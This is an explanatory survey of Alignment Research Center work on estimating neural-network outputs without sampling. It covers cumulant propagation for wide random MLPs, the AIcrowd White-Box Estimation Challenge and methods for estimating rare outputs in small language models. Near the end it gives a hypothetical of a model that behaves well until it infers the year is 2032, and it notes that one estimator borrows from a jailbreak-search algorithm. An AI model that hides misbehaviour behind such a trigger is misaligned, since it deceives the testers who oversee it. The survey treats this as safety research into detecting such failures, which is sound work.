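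Other groups also use very small networks but judge success differently. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, participants try to work out which algorithms small networks have learned for tasks such as counting how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten. For the second-largest-number task, ARC found a good part of such an algorithm but still couldn't predict how often the trained network would be wrong. ARC has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The goal is to make accurate estimates rather than identify an algorithm, but the networks are MLPs with random weights.

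## Wide neural networks with random weights

A network with random weights has no learned structure, so it is a natural first test for a method that assumes no structure until someone points it out. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published algorithms that estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any inputs. If the network is wide and not too deep, their estimates are more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents this result as part of the base case for the center's work on trained networks.

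The networks are MLPs with L hidden layers of n numbers each. Each weight comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps the values about the same size from layer to layer. The input is a list of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

### One network instead of all networks

Most theory about wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, as Dunbar and Aaronson did for their version of the no-coincidence conjecture. That average is useless here because every weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive, so each output averages exactly zero over all networks.

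A particular network's outputs don't average zero. With one hidden layer, each hidden neuron averages about 0.56 after the ReLU, so each output averages about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights. That sum has a standard deviation of √2, so an output's average is typically about 0.8 from zero, and an algorithm has to read the weights to find that average.

Physicists call an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched" and an average over all weights "annealed". Wu and colleagues estimate the quenched average, and average over networks only when they measure the error. Their guarantees therefore apply to typical random networks and allow large errors on a few unusual ones.

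### Cumulants

The algorithms describe the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance. Higher-order cumulants measure dependence among three or more variables that means and covariances miss. To define them, we split a product into groups in every possible way. For three variables, writing κ for a cumulant,

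E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Every term except the last depends only on means and covariances, so κ(X,Y,Z) is whatever they leave unexplained.

The circuit (a AND (a XOR b)) AND b never outputs 1, but covariance propagation gives it a 1/8 probability of doing so. Covariance propagation leaves out the third-order cumulant of a, b and a XOR b, which is −1/8. Adding this to 1/8 gives the correct answer of 0.

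For jointly Gaussian variables, all cumulants above the second order are zero. If their means are also zero, the formula for the expected product of four variables reduces to Isserlis's sum over three pairings.

Cumulants are well suited to describing wide random networks because each neuron receives a weighted sum of n values from the previous layer. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian when n is large, so its higher-order cumulants are small. We can keep the cumulants up to some order K and set the rest to zero. A larger K gives a more accurate estimate in a wide network but requires more computation.

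### Cumulant propagation

The algorithm goes through the network once:

1. Start with the input's cumulants. All means are 0, all variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants exactly. The list of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Cumulants of order k need k multiplications by W.
3. At each activation function, estimate the cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs.
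4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. After the last matrix, return the means.

ARC classifies this as a deduction-projection estimator, like its half-space algorithm. The projection drops the high-order cumulants, and all the error arises in step 3. The estimate has no error for a network with a single hidden layer, because the values entering that layer are exactly Gaussian.

Step 3 uses the same Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1 and so on) as the half-space algorithm. For a standard Gaussian variable Z, the k-th Hermite coefficient of an activation function φ is

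c_k = E[φ(Z) He_k(Z)],

where He_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. The function is then the sum of the terms c_k He_k(z)/k!. For ReLU, c₀ and c₂ are both 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, while c₁ is 1/2, c₃ is 0 and c₄ is −1/√(2π). Neurons with other means and variances have their own coefficients, which the algorithm calculates separately for each neuron.

These coefficients determine how an activation function changes a covariance. If two standard Gaussian inputs have correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is the sum of c_k² ρ^k/k! over all k from 1 upwards. For ReLU this is

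ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

At ρ = 0.5, the first two terms are 0.125 and 0.0199, which add up to 0.1449. The exact covariance is 0.1453.

Two different neurons in a wide random network are usually much less correlated than this. Their typical correlation is about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. With K = 2, the algorithm therefore uses only the first term for pairs of different neurons.

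Activation functions also create higher-order cumulants where there were none. If three inputs are Gaussian with pairwise covariances C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃, the main part of the outputs' third-order cumulant is

c₁²c₂ (C₁₂C₂₃ + C₁₂C₁₃ + C₁₃C₂₃).

If the inputs have a third-order cumulant, the algorithm multiplies it by c₁³ and adds the result. Wu and colleagues give a general formula for cumulants of any order, with one term for each way of linking the neurons through the cumulants of their inputs.

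### The same neuron twice

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and in this case the correlation is 1 at any network width. The first term of the series then gives a variance of 0.25, and the first two terms give 0.330, while the exact value is 0.341.

Even the smaller of these errors would make the estimated variances in the next layer about 3 per cent too low. The estimates for all neurons would be off in the same direction, so the errors wouldn't cancel, and a wider network wouldn't reduce them. The same problem affects higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once.

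The remedy is to expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For a neuron's variance, the algorithm calculates the averages of φ(Z) and φ(Z)² and subtracts the square of the first from the second. Both are integrals over a single Gaussian variable, and for ReLU they have exact formulas. More generally, Wu and colleagues track what they call power cumulants, such as κ(X²,Y), and recover the ordinary cumulants from them:

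κ(X,X,Y) = κ(X²,Y) − 2κ(X)κ(X,Y).

When K is odd, the algorithm also needs some information about cumulants of order K + 1. Most of these are small enough to drop, but those in which every neuron appears an even number of times are larger. With K = 1, for example, dropping all second-order cumulants would ignore every neuron's variance. The algorithm keeps one extra number, the full trace, which adds up the cumulants in which the neurons appear in pairs. For K = 1, this is the sum of the variances. One number is enough because each neuron in the next layer has n random incoming weights, which largely average out the differences between the variances.

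When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments to test them, the error stopped shrinking as the width increased, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Why the network has to be wide

A three-neuron example shows what goes wrong when the values aren't close to Gaussian. Two ReLU neurons receive standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.5. A third neuron applies a ReLU to the first neuron's output minus the second's. Its true average output is 0.199.

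The difference that enters the third neuron has mean 0 and variance 0.391. If it were Gaussian, the third neuron would have an average output of 0.249, which is 25 per cent too high. But the difference is far from Gaussian, because it is exactly 0 on the third of inputs where the first two neurons are both off. Its fourth-order cumulant is 0.301, and including the term for this cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.229, which removes about 40 per cent of the error.

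In a network of width 256, the third neuron would receive a sum of 256 outputs with random weights. That sum would be much closer to Gaussian, and the corrections from higher-order cumulants would be much smaller.

### Earlier versions of the method

Most of these ideas are older. Wu and colleagues trace this work back to Frey and Hinton, who in 1999 published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron with a Gaussian input. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues explained how to propagate cumulants through an MLP using Hermite expansions, and used the method to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Their implementation and error analysis focused on means and covariances. Christiano and colleagues proposed cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits the same year. Wright and colleagues derived the series for covariances in 2024.

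The new parts are the extension to any order K, the treatment of repeated neurons, and an analysis of the error in wide random networks. ARC says it did not find the details that make the method accurate until it had adopted the goal of outperforming sampling.

### Cost and guaranteed accuracy

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems. Both assume that the number of hidden layers is fixed while the width n grows, and that the activation functions are polynomials. The target error ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

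- The basic algorithm achieves a mean squared error on the order of ε² in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
- If ε² is also at most on the order of 1/n², a factorized version achieves this in time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling.

The theorems cover only polynomial activation functions, so they don't apply to the ReLU networks in the main experiments. Extending the proofs to other activation functions raises technical difficulties, which Wu and his co-authors believe more work would overcome.

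The factorized version returns the same estimate as the basic one but stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly, using n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. With K = 3, a full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries. The products in the formula above suggest why one can avoid storing them all, since C₁₂C₂₃ comes from a covariance matrix with only n² entries. The factorized version is available only for K of at least 3.

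The table shows how the error and the number of operations grow, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the number of operations sampling takes to reach the same error.

| K | Mean squared error at fixed depth | Basic algorithm | Factorized algorithm | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n²L | – | n³L |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³L | – | n⁴L |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴L | n³L² | n⁵L |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵L | n⁴L² | n⁶L |

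At exactly these errors, the basic algorithm takes n times less computation than sampling, and the factorized one takes n² times less at a fixed depth. The savings guaranteed by the theorems are smaller by a factor of n because the theorems also cover target errors in between. For example, reaching an error slightly below 1/n³ requires K = 4, which takes n times as much computation as K = 3, whereas sampling needs only slightly more.

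Constant factors reduce the advantage at practical widths. For K = 3, the largest term in the factorized algorithm's operation count is 30n³L². An "augmented" version keeps part of the next order of cumulants, which provides an intermediate option between one value of K and the next.

### Experiments at width 256

In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and K from 1 to 4. They tested five random networks in each setting and measured the true averages by sampling about 17 billion inputs.

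At width 256, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, and by around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they still beat sampling for small K but did worse than sampling at K = 4. Results were similar with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh.

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The gain from cumulant propagation in shallow networks is much larger.

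The error fell as 1/n^K in wide networks, as predicted. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

The error also grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that it is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. If the error scales this way, going from 4 to 8 hidden layers with K = 4 multiplies it by 16. The factorized algorithm also needs about 4 times as much computation, while sampling needs only twice as much to keep its error the same. Relative to sampling, the algorithm therefore becomes about 32 times less efficient, which is enough to eliminate most or all of a 10- to 100-fold advantage.

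These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The algorithms still beat sampling in running time on modern graphics processors for networks with 2 hidden layers, but they generally did worse by this measure than by operation count. Much of the time was spent on a small share of the operations, which ran in slow Python code.

The counts are also somewhat idealised. A cumulant doesn't depend on the order of its variables, so an efficient program would calculate each one only once. Wu and his co-authors wrote a program that repeats these calculations, but they left the repeats out of the count. For fourth-order cumulants in a wide network, the adjusted count for multiplying by a weight matrix is only about 5/32 of the operations the program performs. Wu and his co-authors expect that better code would need only the adjusted number of operations, but nobody has yet shown this.

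### Rare events

Cumulant propagation has its largest advantage where sampling is weakest, in estimating the probability of rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU of a network with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so the average output was the probability of passing the test. The network had width 256 and three layers of ReLUs before the test. The factorized algorithm with K = 3 took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs.

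With 5,695 samples, ordinary sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, about 2 in a million. It remained the best method tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

Two other baselines used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the final input. One assumed that the input was Gaussian, while the other also estimated its third-order cumulant. In the rare range, the second baseline did better than the first, and cumulant propagation did better than both. Third-order cumulants therefore matter for rare events, and calculating them from the weights was more accurate than estimating them from samples.

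For the rarest events in the test, no method did much better than guessing zero. The probability of an extreme value can depend on cumulants far beyond the third order, which the algorithm assumes are zero. Christiano and colleagues' example of the balls on the pool table has the same difficulty.

### Training on the estimates

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so one can use them to train a network by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16. Both had 4 hidden layers.

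They treated the two networks as one larger network that received the same input twice. Cumulant propagation with K = 2 then estimated the means, variances and covariances of all the outputs. If A is a teacher output and B is the matching student output, these give the average squared difference:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A,B).

Ordinary training estimated the same quantity from 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar number of operations. Both methods ran for 256 steps. Training on the estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

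One likely reason is that the student stops being random as it learns, while the algorithm's guarantees only cover random networks. Also, sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel over many steps, but cumulant propagation's errors are systematic, so training can compound them.

### Deep, narrow and recurrent networks

At a fixed depth, cumulant propagation eventually outperforms sampling as the network gets wider. Nobody knows how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width. The conjectured error depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width, which stays constant in that case. Wu and his co-authors believe that some method without sampling can keep its accuracy as depth grows, but they haven't found one.

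Cumulant propagation has a separate problem on narrow networks, where the only way to refine the estimate is to raise K, and this doesn't always help. Sampling can reach any accuracy on a network of fixed width if it runs long enough. In a discussion of an ARC progress update by Eric (2025), one commenter noted that many of the series involved are "asymptotic", meaning they never formally converge. Adding terms to such a series improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it worse. The commenter expected this to matter when a lot of computation is available and the error must be very small.

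The theorems also require independent weights in every layer, which rules out recurrent networks because they use the same matrix at every step. One could still run cumulant propagation on a random recurrent network, but after the first step the matrix multiplies values that already depend on it, so the proof no longer shows that the dropped cumulants are small. Values in very wide random recurrent networks are still approximately Gaussian, so these networks differ less from the ones the theorems cover than trained networks do. Wu and colleagues list weights from non-independent distributions among their open problems.

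The same difficulty is harder to handle in trained networks, where the Alignment Research Center expects particular high-order cumulants to become important. An algorithm that keeps only the low orders would leave these out, so it would need advice about which high-order cumulants to track.

Finally, the method needs an exact description of the input distribution, but developers usually know a real system's inputs only through examples. ARC would accept using examples to learn about the inputs, as long as the estimate of what the network does with them is mechanistic. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

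### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC hopes that its contest with AIcrowd will produce methods that cope better with depth. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron. The ranking depends only on the last layer. According to AIcrowd, a program's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used / computation allowed),

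and lower scores are better. Using less than half of the budget therefore brings no further reward. A program that exceeds the budget receives the score for guessing zero everywhere.

The first round opened on 28 May 2026. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced much deeper networks from 18 June, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) then announced a switch to wider, shallower ones.

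| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

The budget in every round is enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The main prizes total $150,000, including $100,000 for Phase 2.

Entrants may use any method, including sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Each phase also has a prize for the most useful algorithmic idea. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* give preference to mechanistic methods for this prize, so it could go to an entry with a worse score.

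Phase 1 did not turn out as ARC expected. AIcrowd reported that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling, and said it had changed the network's shape for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

One successful approach replaced random inputs with a fixed set of very evenly spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used a set designed to give exact averages for polynomials up to degree five. The entry's score on the public networks was 4.2 times better than the contest's reference score for ordinary sampling. Although the inputs aren't random, the method still generalises from them, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

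*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with the help of a language model, is the most detailed account of the entries. It reports that another participant proved that, for very wide networks of this depth, no such fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with positive weights could have an average error more than about 0.02 per cent lower than that of the best-known construction. Better estimates would then have to come from methods that adapt to the particular network or process each input with less computation.

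The survey also covers Team Puffi's improved form of cumulant propagation, which tracks third-order cumulants in full and compresses the fourth-order ones into a few patterns. On 30 test networks, its error at layer 32 was 77 per cent lower than that of the factorized algorithm with K = 3, and 48 per cent lower than with K = 4, using about 1/200 of the computation. A better treatment of high-order cumulants therefore helps a great deal in deep networks, but this method's error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions.

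The Phase 1 ranking calls for some caution. jamesrahenry reports that two entries at the top had errors far lower than any published method could explain, and that they disappeared after a final rescoring. In the contest forum post *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) pointed to an entry that used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one, which could mean that the program recognised the public networks. The organisers plan to rerun the entries on new networks for the final ranking.

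The change of shape in Phase 2 should help cumulant propagation considerably. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured error for K = 3 is 512 times smaller. L/n was also 1/64 in the experiments with 4 hidden layers at width 256, where the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. Compute is now the obstacle. Going by the largest terms in Wu and his co-authors' counts, K = 2 would use about 5 per cent of the Phase 2 budget, but the factorized algorithm with K = 3 would need nearly four times the budget. An entrant would have to reduce the compute K = 3 needs or improve on K = 2.

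*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early Phase 2 entry that took a weighted average of the two approaches, with 75 per cent covariance propagation and 25 per cent sampling. It used about 9 per cent of the budget and lowered the baseline's error by about 25 per cent. One would expect this improvement if the two errors were unrelated and the squared error of sampling were three times that of covariance propagation.

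Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and written descriptions are due a week later. The organisers haven't published final results for either phase. A participant on the forum says the organisers will announce the winners on 15 November.

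## Rare outputs of small language models

The networks in ARC's contest have random weights and Gaussian inputs, whereas language models have trained weights and text inputs. ARC's closest work to that case came before it adopted the goal of matching sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested four methods on three small transformers.

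A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for coming next. In this experiment the model M always outputs the token with the highest logit. Given a distribution D of inputs and a target token t, the problem is to estimate

Pr[M(x) = t], where x is a random input from D.

The target token stands in for a catastrophic output. A filter could easily block a single token, but the same question applies to any output that a program can recognise. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that one could even define "buggy code" formally, as code in which GPT-4 reports a bug when asked.

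Mark Xu gives the example of testing a model on a million samples. An output with a probability of one in a billion has a 99.9 per cent chance of never appearing in those samples, in which case sampling estimates its probability as 0. Otherwise it usually appears once, and the estimate is one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. Such an output could still matter if the model runs billions of times, or if the inputs change after testing in a way that makes it more common.

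### Models and inputs

The transformers have one, two and four layers and were trained on web text and code. In each, the matrix that turns the final 512 activations into logits for 48,262 tokens has about 25 million weights, compared with 432 in the entire recurrent network that ARC couldn't fully explain.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, Python tokens followed by a colon, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, each token is independent of the others. The inputs therefore look little like real text, but the probability of any input is easy to calculate because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

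For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs. The rarest tokens each appear only about four times in that many runs, so the values treated as their true probabilities have a typical error of nearly 50%.

Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that much computation, sampling would miss a one-in-100,000 output about half the time and would almost always miss the rarer ones.

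### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of an input under D and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average is still correct:

Pr[M(x) = t] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × 1(M(x) = t)],

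where E_q is an average over inputs from the new distribution and 1(M(x) = t) is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model outputs t only when three positions contain three particular tokens, each with probability 1/1,000, so t has a probability of one in a billion. If we sample inputs with each of the three probabilities raised to 1/2, an eighth of them produce t. To correct for the change, we weight each of those inputs by (0.001/0.5)³, or eight in a billion, and an eighth of that is one in a billion again. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the probability of t to within about 8 per cent.

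A good q is hard to find. If another set of three tokens triggers the same output equally often, the true probability is about two in a billion. A q that almost never produces the second set will nearly always give an estimate of one in a billion. The formula remains correct on average only because q very occasionally produces an input with an enormous weight. The ideal q would make all the triggering inputs more common by the same factor.

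Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing q. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. For position i, it uses

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where sᵢ(xᵢ) is a score for placing the token xᵢ there and T is a constant that controls how strongly the scores count. The scores come from the gradient of the target's logit, which gives a linear estimate of how much the logit would change if xᵢ replaced the current token. ITGIS averages this estimate over inputs from q. With T = 1, a token that scores 3 points more than another becomes about 20 times more common relative to it.

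This works poorly when the target's logit depends on combinations of tokens. If the logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, ITGIS can make them match more often only by favouring particular tokens in both positions, so it rarely samples the other matching pairs.

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the whole input by the target's logit M_t(x):

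q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T).

This distribution can favour combinations of tokens, but there is no simple way to draw from it directly. MHIS instead takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the logit, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under q. The weight of each input is proportional to exp(−M_t(x)/T), and the constant of proportionality is set so that the weights average 1. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training.

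### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on random inputs from D, fits a distribution to the resulting activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. It doesn't need an input that produces the target.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It treats this difference as Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and estimates the probability as

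Pr[N(μ, σ²) ≥ 0].

Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula that behaves similarly for rare events. If the mean is 6 standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about one in a billion. Small errors matter a great deal this far from the mean. Raising σ by 10 per cent makes the estimate about 25 times larger, and a distribution that looks Gaussian near its centre may not be Gaussian that far out.

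Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, recalled that Gaussian models of the logits did badly for this reason. But one part of the approach, splitting the activations into two pieces, proved useful without the Gaussian assumption. It became Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which has four steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the final matrix.
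2. Change coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is called whitening.
3. Split each activation vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and calculate the share of the n² combinations for which t has the highest logit.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/n²) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ produces t.

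With 65,536 samples there are about 4.3 billion combinations of a and b, as many as the inputs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. QLD can count the combinations that give t the highest logit without checking each one. For a fixed b, each other token sets one linear limit on a, so the values of a that give t the highest logit form an interval. After sorting the a's, a program can quickly count how many fall inside it.

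QLD again uses the presumption of independence, this time by treating a and b as independent. It works well only if both parts contribute about equally to the rare output. Suppose t requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each with a probability of about 1 in 31,600. Each should appear about twice among 65,536 samples, even though the probability of both occurring together is only one in a billion. If t instead depended on a alone, the samples would almost certainly contain no suitable a, and recombining wouldn't help. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t.

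Whitening removes correlations but doesn't make the two parts independent. For example, let (a, b) be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. Then a and b are uncorrelated and never both 1, but QLD would estimate the probability that both are 1 as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

### Results

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of other target tokens. For ordinary sampling, which nearly always returns 0, this amounts to guessing the best constant.

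| Method | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | Each token affects the logit separately and linearly | Better of the two importance samplers on smaller models |
| MHIS | The random walk reaches most kinds of triggering input | Better of the two on larger models |
| QLD | Two parts of the activations are independent | Worse than both importance samplers |
| GLD | The logit difference is Gaussian | Barely better than a constant |

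Wu and Hilton believe that MHIS overtook ITGIS because larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. The losses also varied considerably between input distributions.

A method whose estimates were always ten times too high would receive a perfect score, because the correction before scoring would divide them all by ten. The comparison therefore measures how well each method distinguishes more likely targets from less likely ones, rather than how accurate its raw estimates are. A developer could make this correction only if they already knew some of the true probabilities.

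### Finding examples without explaining them

Importance sampling had an advantage here because it was often possible to find inputs that triggered the rare output. It runs the whole model on those inputs, so its estimate reflects every interaction between tokens and layers. QLD uses only activations from ordinary inputs, so it relies on assumptions about how they would combine in cases outside that sample.

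Importance sampling was the most accurate method in the experiment, but it isn't an explanation in ARC's sense, because it only produces a weighted list of inputs. It doesn't describe what in the network makes those inputs produce the target, and it relies on them being representative of the triggering inputs it missed.

This approach fails if nobody can find a triggering input. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular SHA-256 output, although the heuristic argument immediately gives that output's probability. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a similar concern about AI systems, which may have too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

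Hilton describes a version of Xu's date-checking system in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give it forged newspaper articles, but it might detect inconsistencies in them. They could instead randomise the details they can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the possible articles would be convincing. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three are active. A method that analyses the model's internals could detect this even if nobody had found an article that activates all three.

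Training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output would also work differently under the two approaches. Importance sampling would involve finding harmful cases and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could provide a training signal without any such cases, although Wu and Hilton didn't test this.

Wu and Hilton's experiment also didn't include the strongest available samplers. The Alignment Research Center mentions Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton left it out because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

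### From language models to random networks

Gabriel Wu says activation extrapolation is based on simplified deduction-projection estimators. QLD does combine a and b by a heuristic argument, but it gets almost everything else from samples. It measures the correlations between activations on random inputs and assumes they hold in general, which ARC's later rule forbids. It also assumes the sampled values of a and b are representative. A mechanistic method would have to deduce the activations' distribution from the weights and the input distribution, layer by layer, as covariance propagation does.

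QLD also uses only the last layer's activations. At Hilton's talk, a listener asked in what sense it was a "white-box" method, meaning one that looks inside the model. Hilton agreed the label was somewhat arbitrary, since importance sampling uses gradients, which also depend on the model's internals. He hoped later methods would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

ARC started with random cases, first the half-space problem and then MLPs, because such a method for transformers would have to account for all the structure that training had created. Hilton acknowledged that ARC had not shown that a mechanistic method could match sampling on realistic transformers.

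### Later methods

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), on the same three transformers and eight input distributions.

GA-AMLS divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit. It sets a threshold, discards the activations that score below it, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping their scores from falling below the threshold. It raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches zero, where the target has the highest logit. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of activations that passed each threshold. If one in ten passes at each of nine thresholds, the estimate is one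 in a billion.

The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, for each whitened coordinate. In their tuning experiments, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss. The method treats the coordinates as independent, may reach activations that no actual input could produce, and is slower than QLD. Because it fits a distribution to sampled activations, it isn't mechanistic by ARC's standard either.

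Parulekar and Liu also introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could compare the methods without first fitting the estimates to the true probabilities. Users can choose how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did better than ITGIS, MHIS and QLD on the one- and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS, because QLD's estimates tend to be too high. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets, so their lead in the original experiment seems to come partly from the correction, which replaced those zeros with a better guess.

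Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD's overestimates, or GA-AMLS if they have limited time to investigate false alarms. Neither method is very precise for an individual token. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more between targets, and its estimates are sometimes far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu trace these underestimates to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails. They haven't tested whether their results hold for larger models, realistic prompts or outputs longer than one token.

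Several groups have studied longer outputs, but they generally ask a different question. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt when it chooses its words partly at random. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the answers, as in importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu also discuss 2025 work by Jones and colleagues, who use extreme value statistics to forecast, from a small set of queries, how risks will grow when a model handles many more.

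*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* extrapolates between models instead. The method measures how often an interpolated version of the model fails at settings where failures are common, then extends the trend to the model of interest. For example, if the failure rate fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent over equal steps, the method would predict 0.01 per cent for the next step. This works for any pass-or-fail test, including multi-turn conversations. But the trend is only an observed regularity. The method doesn't explain from the network's internals why the trend should continue, and it may not hold in other settings.

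## Trained networks and large models

Cumulant propagation deduces its estimates from a network's weights, but its guarantees cover only random weights. The methods tested on small language models work with trained weights but rely on samples. ARC wants a method that deduces estimates from trained weights. AIcrowd, which runs the contest on random networks, calls this "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard". Apart from the hand analyses of AlgZoo's networks, ARC has published one concrete attempt, on a network with only two layers of weights.

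### A two-layer network with a trained second layer

The network takes n₀ independent Gaussian inputs, passes them through one very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons and returns a single number. It applies an activation function in the hidden layer and another at the output. The first-layer weights W are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights v, which determine how the hidden neurons are combined.

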